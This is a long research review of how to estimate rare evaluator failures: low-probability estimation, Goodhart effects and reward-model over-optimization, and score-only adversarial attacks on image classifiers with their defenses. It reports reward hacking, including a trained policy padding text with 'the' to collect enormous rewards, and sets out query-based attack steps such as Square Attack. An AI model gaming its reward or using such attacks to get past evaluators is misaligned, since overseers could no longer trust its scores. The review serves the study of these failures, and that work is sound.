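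In one test, researchers asked four Anthropic models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used to make the forecasts. The method's assumptions don't cover a user who changes strategy after a refusal or a selector that changes what it generates.

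### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, study a harder version of this problem that they call low-probability estimation. They want to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to show up in random samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a test where they could check the estimates. They fed three small language models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular token chosen in advance.

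For each model and source, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost always have returned zero.

The more successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If a failing input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. One of these methods finds promising inputs with a technique adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts that make chatbots break their rules. In effect, the method is an attack with this correction added. Wu and Hilton note that any attack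 can be turned into an estimator this way if someone can calculate the correction.

An attack alone shows only that an error exists, whereas a corrected attack estimates p, the probability that a single draw hits the error. A selector would need roughly 1/p draws to find it. Estimating p requires a broader search than an ordinary attack because, as Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation*, concentrating on a tiny subset of the failures leads to enormous corrections, which make the estimate very noisy.

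A second group of methods does not need to find a failing input. The best of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the network's internal activations just before the output for many random inputs. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. It thus turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones and counts how many would produce the target token. This method did worse than importance sampling but clearly better than random sampling. Fitting a normal curve to the outputs was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

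Wu and Hilton still think methods of the second kind are worth pursuing, because search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the same test and found problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no failing input and returned exactly zero. Partly to deal with these zeros, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, but those probabilities are not available outside an experiment. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate the probability of rare events,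 because two parts of a record can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the failure, copies them and varies the copies slightly. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the older Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it erred on the high side, which may be the better way to err when deciding whether a selector is safe to use.

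All these experiments are far from practice. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the failures were single tokens that a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or plans carried out in the world.

### Estimates from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on estimating probabilities from the structure of a network, with little or no sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why this could help. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and observing it would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples.

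The estimate assumes the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network for which this kind of mistake could easily be made. The network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the results agree. They always do, but an estimator that analyzes one layer at a time and treats the two results as unrelated would put the chance of agreement at 50%.

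So far, the clearest successes are with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. Its method calculates approximate statistics of the activations, such as averages and correlations, layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat random sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which is what low-probability estimation needs.

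Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step, following the network as training changes it, should be much harder. Even the base case is incomplete, because the methods break down as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened a public contest to improve the methods, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

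ARC had conjectured that a structural estimator could always beat random sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, but also a counterexample to the general claim, found by an internal OpenAI model. The weaker conjecture, that a structural estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, is still open. For trained language models, the practical choices are still to search for failures or to extrapolate from the network's activations. If a search finds nothing, the model could still have a one-in-a-billion flaw.

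## When stronger selection stops adding value

The point at which searching harder stops helping depends mostly on how often the evaluator makes very large errors and whether those errors tend to fall on bad options.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Adult height is light-tailed, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth is heavy-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws and 10 about once in 10²³. A heavy-tailed variable with P(X > x) = 1/x³ exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and 10 once in 1,000.

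Kwa and colleagues study a selector that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold t. Raising t has much the same effect as raising n in best-of-n. Assuming that the error X is independent of the value V, they prove two theorems about what the selector gets as t grows:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the selected options returns to the average of all options.
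- If the error is light-tailed and the value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options rises without limit.

The exact conditions are slightly stronger. In the heavy-tailed case, the error must be "subexponential", meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does. The value's tail must also be thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. In the light-tailed case, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) must approach zero as t grows.

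Comparing an option worth 2 with an option worth 0 shows why the tail matters so much. To reach the threshold t, the better option needs an error of t − 2, while the other needs an error of t. The table shows how many times more likely the better option is to reach the threshold.

| Error | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
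| Standard normal | 4,700 | 82 million | 10⁸⁶ |

With heavy-tailed errors, an option that needs an error of 98 to pass the threshold is hardly more likely to pass than a less valuable option that needs 100, so selection at high thresholds barely favors true value. With normal errors, each further increase in error is much less likely than the last, so true value becomes the easier way to reach a high score.

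Exponential errors are the borderline case, in which the better option keeps the same advantage at every threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out an example where value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold increases, the average value of the selected options rises at first, then stays at 0.58 if the errors average 1, or at 0.90 if they average 0.1.

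These results hold in the limit, and a real search stops well before it. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, mostly with errors that had half the standard deviation of the value. With normal errors, the winner's value kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never raised the winner's value.

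A KL penalty doesn't necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the original model produces outputs scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises this to 10/t, which adds more than 10 to the average score. At t = 1,000, the policy produces these outputs 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it produces them 0.001% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so if the extreme scores are errors, true value hardly changes. If the scores had a normal tail instead, the policy at t = 1,000 would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

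Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training produces them. But training did produce one when the researchers added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's scores. The policy filled its text with "the" and received rewards above a billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this.

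### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues also tested two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

Most of the results suggest light tails. The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimate of tail thickness was consistent with a light one. A direct attack on Starling also found no enormous scores.

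This is only indirect evidence about errors, because the measurements are of U, not X. If the score is light-tailed, the error probably is too, since otherwise heavy tails in V and X would have to cancel. The sample size is a bigger problem, because a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 outputs had an 85% chance of not appearing among the 16,000 texts.

### The measured curves

Experiments had already shown that optimizing harder against a reward model does not always help, though it should if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of value. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimization proceeds. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized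 a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α says how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

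The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and the gain disappears at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. So if the formula holds, overshooting the best n by a factor of two or three reduces the gain very little.

At a given KL, best-of-n had usually improved the answers more than reinforcement learning but also over-optimized more, so two selectors with equal KL may have exploited the evaluator to different degrees. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and peaked at a higher gold score. KL is still a useful measure for a fixed method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)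 found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and gave no better gold score at a given KL than training without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

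The gold model is a convenient stand-in for human raters, but it leaves out their mistakes. Proxy and gold models of the same type may also share errors that a person would notice.

### Errors that depend on value

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't make value fall as selection gets stronger. They suspect that optimization moves answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a proxy that learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Such an error isn't independent of value, because the same change that raises the error makes the answer worse.

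Kwa and colleagues think dependence is probably why light-tailed reward models still lead to over-optimization. But they sampled only two open reward models, and they can't rule out that the OpenAI models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails.

It isn't enough for the errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is standard normal, options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a large spread, and all other options have no error. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a lucky error, because honest options that good are much rarer. However hard the selector searches, the average value of its picks stays limited. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because among the mediocre options the better ones still have an advantage.)

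Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If value and error are jointly normal, the share of a very high score that is true value is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

With standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, as before, a correlation of 0.5 lowers this share from 80% to 71%. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that value keeps rising under selection as long as it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, the share can turn negative, and selection then steadily lowers value. This happens, for instance, when the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with value.

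Error that is heavy-tailed and also depends on value can do more damage than error with only one of these properties. In another of their examples, the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options, so stronger selection drives the value of the selected options to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is less heavy, because very large errors are then even more concentrated on worthless options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As selection gets stronger in this case, the expected value of the selected options falls without limit.

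### How many samples are too many

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) try to determine when to stop increasing n, without assuming independence. They start from ε², the evaluator's average squared error on the generator's outputs. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so the average squared error on its picks is at most nε², and the typical error is at most ε√n. Their upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy therefore has two parts. One shrinks like 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the other grows like ε√n.

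Suppose ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 100 draws, the typical error of the picks is at most 0.1. At 10,000 draws the limit is 1, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. An evaluator that is perfect except for an error of 1 on one output in 10,000 has exactly this ε, and at 10,000 draws best-of-n usually picks the flawed output. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n loses about as much as the growing term allows. These are worst cases, and an evaluator with the same ε but small, evenly spread errors would do much better.

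They also propose a selection rule that avoids this problem. It gives each output a probability proportional to

(original probability) · max(0, score − λ),

where λ is a cutoff that depends on a setting β. Doubling an output's lead over the cutoff only doubles its weight, and the rule can't make any output more than roughly (maximum score)/β times as likely as before. Extra draws make the selection follow this formula more closely, but don't make it greedier. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new rule's accuracy didn't fall. The guarantee is a floor, so performance above the floor can still drop. The best β also depends on ε, which developers usually don't know.

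Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for any bounded true reward, the winner's expected value either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which they call the hacking threshold and try to find directly.

This claim isn't true in general. Suppose that options are good if they score between the median and the top 1%, or within the top 1 in 100,000, and are worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good option 49% of the time at n = 1, 90% at n = 10, 1% at n = 1,000, and almost always at n = 1,000,000. The claim does hold if value, plotted against score, has only one peak.

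The HedgeTune algorithm needs a sample of options with both proxy and true scores to find the threshold. The true scores could perhaps come from a better but more expensive evaluator. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among n draws with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large λ makes it ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment, the proxy was made misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft best-of-n got around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning works for common errors like these, but the sample can easily miss a rare flaw.

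Another option is to use several reward models at once. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which develops a cautious version of best-of-n for a single reward model, cites earlier work finding that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They also take more compute to run.

The amount of training data puts a further limit on useful selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

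σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the method knows nothing about the rest, so at best it finds the top one among those it has seen. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 37%.

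Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The gold score at the best n (up to 8,192) grew roughly as √(log M), and fits using √M or M were far worse. The square root is less certain, because log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy.

### Harm without random error

A proxy can also fail without randomness, because it leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy depends on only some of these features. Maximizing it completely drives every other feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still devoted to those features could be used to raise the proxy.

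In Neth's example, value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the available states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where x and y are at least zero. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the starting state is x = y = 3, with a value of 6, but a small gain if it is x = y = 2, with a value of 4. So omitting y from the proxy doesn't alone guarantee harm.

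Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that harm follows from a technical condition called Compactness. Neth objects that their theorem shows harm only if the neglected features can fall low enough, and that the condition excludes any value function with a worst possible level. Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every best available state keeps at least one neglected feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy can't produce the best result. Under Actual Balance, some neglected feature starts above its minimum, and every available state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

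Actual Balance seems plausible for many real proxies. A university department that maximizes its number of publications may do well for a while, but if the significance of its papers drops to nothing, it would have been better off not trying. In the notation U = V + X, the error in the happiness example is −y, so the search increases the error by lowering y, which destroys value.

These results apply to the end of an optimization that can reach any available state, and they don't show how soon the harm begins. Best-of-n from a generator whose outputs always have some beauty won't reach the corner where y = 0. Neth's most practical suggestion is "chill optimization", which means stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. Someone has to notice whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it.

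## Search that sees only the score

Many search methods, unlike best-of-n, use each score to decide what to try next. This lets them reach options that independent sampling would almost never produce. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from attacks on image classifiers that return scores but not gradients.

In a typical attack of this kind, the attacker starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly and may change each color value by at most 0.05, on the scale from 0 to 1. If any wrong label will do, the attacker tries to lower the margin

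L = (score of the right label) − (highest score of any other label).

Once L falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong label. Without gradients, the attacker has to send in modified images, called queries, to find out which changes lower L.

### Estimating the gradient

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the gradient from differences between scores. They add a little random noise to the image and query it, then subtract the same noise and query again. If the first version scores higher for the label they want, that noise points roughly uphill. Repeating this with many noise patterns u, each scaled by a small number σ, gives

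estimated gradient = average of u · [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] / 2σ,

where P is the score for the wanted label. They then take a PGD step in the estimated direction and start again from the new image.

Measuring the slope along each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take over 3,000 queries. An estimate from 50 noise patterns takes only 100, but it is poor, and the score rises only about 13% as fast along the estimated direction as along the true gradient. The rest of each step goes sideways in a random direction, so over many steps the sideways parts mostly cancel while the uphill parts add up.

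Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images (100 in the last row below), with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each. Causing a specific wrong label is harder than causing just any mistake.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

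When only the top label is visible, the attacker can build a substitute score by adding noise to the image many times and counting how often the wanted label comes out. Hiding the scores didn't prevent the attack, but it raised the number of queries needed more than 200-fold. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 for one commercial image service. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with full scores and $6,500 with labels only.

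An attacker can also save queries by reusing information from earlier steps. The method in *Prior Convictions* (2018) relies on the gradient changing little from one step to the next and being similar for neighboring pixels. It succeeded more often than the method above, with about half the queries.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, don't estimate a gradient at all. Their algorithm makes random changes and keeps the ones that help:

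1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each color by the full 0.05.
2. Pick a random square and choose again, at random, whether to raise or lower each color inside it.
3. Query the result. Keep it if L is lower than before, and otherwise go back.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, this attack fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on every image it had labeled correctly. The attack took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. On another network the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

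Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran all three methods on ResNet-50 under the same limits, and each succeeded more than 99% of the time. Successful attacks took an average of 1,406 queries with the original gradient estimates, 428 with the method from *Prior Convictions* and 74 with Square Attack.

The squares matter because image networks process small patches of neighboring pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels scattered at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

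On some networks, score-only search beats white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on handwritten digits to withstand small changes to each pixel, but they limited the total length of the change (to 2.5) instead. PGD, with full access to the gradients and 100 restarts, left the network 36% accurate, while a single run of Square Attack cut its accuracy to 2.4%. This happens when gradients are uninformative even though errors are close by. For example, a network that rounds every pixel to black or white has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but a large enough random change can still flip a pixel. Under the per-pixel limit that the network was trained for, Square Attack and the best white-box attack nearly tied, leaving it 88.25% and 88.13% accurate. White-box attacks did better on some other networks, so gradients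 can make an attack more successful, but attackers without them mostly just need more queries.

### Forty yes-or-no choices

A simple example shows why so few queries are enough. Suppose an option consists of 40 independent yes-or-no choices, and each correct choice adds one point to the score. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, so independent sampling needs about that many draws to find the best one. A hill-climber finds it in 41 queries by scoring one random option, then changing one choice at a time and keeping each change that raises the score. With 41 draws, best-of-n gets about 27 of the 40 choices right, and with a million draws it gets about 35.

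Now suppose that for 10 of the 40 choices, the evaluator rewards the worse setting. The hill-climber picks up all ten errors in its 41 queries, although it is only maximizing the score. An attacker who could recognize these errors but had to sample independently would need about 1,000 draws to get all ten at once. Building on earlier tries therefore matters more in this example than intending to exploit the errors.

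Collecting every error doesn't always make the result worse. If each honest point adds 1 to an option's value and each error subtracts 1, the hill-climber's option is worth 20, compared with about 13 for the best of 41 draws and 10 for a random option. The hill-climber's option is worse than the other two only if each error subtracts more than 3.

Intent can still matter a great deal when both searchers build on earlier attempts. In the experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, both searchers used reinforcement learning, and the one trained to find errors succeeded about twelve times as often.

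The hill-climber needs only 41 queries because each choice affects the score separately. If the choices form four groups of ten, and a group adds to the score only when all ten are right, changing one choice will almost never change the score. A searcher who knows the groups can still work through them one at a time, in at most about 4,100 queries. But if the score rises only when all 40 choices are right, it doesn't show which changes help, and the hill-climber has no advantage over guessing.

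Noise is less of an obstacle. Suppose every score includes random noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the hill-climber queries both versions of a choice once, it picks the wrong one 24% of the time. Averaging 25 queries for each version lowers the error rate to 0.02%. This takes 2,000 queries in total, about 50 times as many as before but far fewer than a trillion.

### Images evolved for confidence

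The clearest example of a selector in this literature is a search that nobody intended as an attack. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, rewarding images only for a classifier's confidence that they belonged to the class. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but got many that people couldn't recognize, including a "starfish" and a "baseball" to which the classifier gave at least 99.6% confidence.

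The algorithm stores the best image so far for every class. At each step it picks one of the stored images, changes it at random and has the classifier score the result. The new image replaces the stored one in every class where it scores higher. An image that starts with a low score as a lizard can therefore, after more changes, end up with a high score as a dog.

What the search found depended heavily on how it represented images. Nguyen and colleagues tried two representations, or encodings:

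- **Pixel by pixel.** Each image is a list of almost 200,000 numbers, which start as random noise and change independently. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. These images looked like static.
- **By pattern.** Each image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color, using functions such as sines and bell curves. One change to this network can alter the whole image, and the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11%.

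Like the squares in Square Attack, the pattern encoding changes many pixels together, so a single change can noticeably affect the score. This is also why its images have regular shapes while the others look like static.

The pattern encoding could produce recognizable pictures. People had already used it to breed some on PicBreeder, a website where visitors choose which images to develop further, and the classifier often gave those pictures sensible labels. But an image can get a high score with only the features that distinguish its class from others. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, but not its shape, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated such a feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

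The classifier was about as confident in the pattern-based images as in real photographs. The search had no photographs to compare the images with, so a fooling image didn't need to outscore a good photograph of a starfish. The selector's mistake came partly from the evaluator's errors and partly from which images the search happened to reach. Some of the resulting images, such as a strawberry and a digital clock, did resemble their class.

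Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the classifiers by retraining them with the fooling images as a separate class. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. For handwritten digits, evolution still found images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds. When they averaged the scores of three ImageNet networks, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, so the networks must share some errors. These networks are old, and the main one mislabeled 43% of ordinary photographs, so current classifiers may do better.

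### Distorting the scores

A defender can try to disrupt score-only search by making score comparisons misleading. Several defenses from 2026 do this without changing the top label, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the network's raw outputs by a new random number for every query. A small number shrinks the gap between the top two labels' scores, which looks like progress to the attacker. On a CIFAR-10 network, this cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 60%, depending on the range of random numbers. Averaging 100 queries per step raised it back to 72–74%. As in the example with 40 choices, averaging removes much of the noise but requires more queries.

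Averaging can't remove a distortion that is the same every time. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compute scores whose gradient points as far from the true gradient as possible, while limiting how much the scores change. This defense cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% with 1,000 queries per image.

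Javeri and colleagues prove that for very small random steps, the chance of wrongly keeping or rejecting a change is at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged about 25° to 28°, which corresponds to a wrong decision about 15% of the time. That error rate alone should only slow the search, since most decisions would still be right. But the attacks that succeeded took only 11 queries on average, so most attacks seem to have either succeeded almost immediately or got stuck.

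In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) try to make attackers get stuck. They divide the range of L into intervals and, within each one, alternate between two rules for what to report. The first rule gives better attacks better scores, while the second gives them worse scores. The second rule also reports lower values of L than the first, so an attacker who lands on it seems to have made progress. Every further improvement within the interval then looks like a step backward, and the attacker can get out only by jumping to the next interval.

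On one ImageNet network, this defense reduced Square Attack's success rate within 2,500 queries from 98% to 28%. An attacker who sometimes accepted apparently worse images, to escape such traps, succeeded 39% of the time. That tactic lowers the success rate even without the defense, since it succeeded only 42% of the time on the same network undefended.

A search that builds on earlier tries also sends many nearly identical queries. Blacklight, a system by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), computes a fingerprint of each incoming image and looks for close matches among earlier ones. It detected most of the attacks they tested within two to six queries, and rejecting the matching queries reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. Independent samples wouldn't produce these near-duplicates, but they would rarely find such close errors.

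### From attackers to selectors

Many selectors work much like these attackers. AlphaEvolve is a hill-climber like Square Attack, and RLHF uses scores to estimate which direction raises the score, though it adjusts a policy's parameters instead of an image's pixels. Score-only attacks therefore give some idea of how quickly a selector might raise the score if each of its choices affects the score more or less independently of the others.

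The defenses are much less relevant to a developer whose own optimizer exploits an evaluator. Such an optimizer is supposed to send many similar queries, and distorting the scores it receives would slow its discovery of real improvements as well as of the evaluator's errors.

The attacks also differ from selection in what they reward. The attacker knows the right label from the start, and the margin L depends on it. A small change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, so its true value V stays fixed and any progress the attacker makes comes from the error X. A selector's score can also rise through V, and the query counts from these attacks don't measure how often it would rise through X instead. The search by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to selection because its reward didn't depend on what the image really showed. But it started from noise and simple patterns, whereas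 a language model in RLHF starts from answers that are often already good.

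## Errors found by filtering real data

A search can also find an evaluator's errors by going through a large supply of existing options and keeping the ones the evaluator gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) to assemble ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that most image classifiers of the time mislabeled.

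### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

They started with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any mix-up between them would be a serious mistake. Confusing two similar breeds of terrier is forgivable, but confusing a Persian cat with a candle isn't. They then took four steps for each class:

1. Download photographs that people had labeled or tagged as the class, from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
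2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photo. Discard the photo if the networks label any crop correctly, or if either gives the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photos of each kind of mistake, such as a Persian cat labeled "lynx".
4. Look through the rest and pick clear photos that show only one of the classes.

The 15% limit removes near misses. If a network is 45% confident that a photo of a Persian cat shows a lynx and 40% confident that it shows a Persian cat, the network's label is wrong, but the photo doesn't qualify.

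Graduate students did the last step by hand over several months. They memorized the classes so they would notice a photo that showed two classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could label about 90% of the finished set correctly.

The paper gives counts for one class, dragonflies:

| Stage | Photos left | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
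| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| After limiting repeated mistakes | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Picked by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

Neither 11% nor 0.1% is the networks' error rate on dragonflies. The 11% may include photos with a wrong label or no visible dragonfly, and it leaves out mistakes that the strict rules discard. The 0.1% mostly reflects how much time the students had, since hundreds more photos on the shortlist would have qualified. If "hundreds" means at least 200, at least 280 of the 1,452 photos, or 19%, were genuine errors. Applying the same share to all 8,925 photos gives about 1,700 errors, or one for every 50 downloads. This is a rough guess, because the third step favors unusual mistakes, which may be genuine more or less often than common ones.

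Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many photos they downloaded across all 200 classes, or how many the students rejected and why. If every class had the same yield as dragonflies, the 7,500 photos would have taken about 7.6 million downloads.

### Errors that networks share

Classifiers of the time were usually at least 90% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos of the same 200 classes. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, was about 2% accurate on ImageNet-A, where random guessing would get 0.5%. If different networks made unrelated mistakes, DenseNet-121 would have done about as well on these photos as on others from the same websites.

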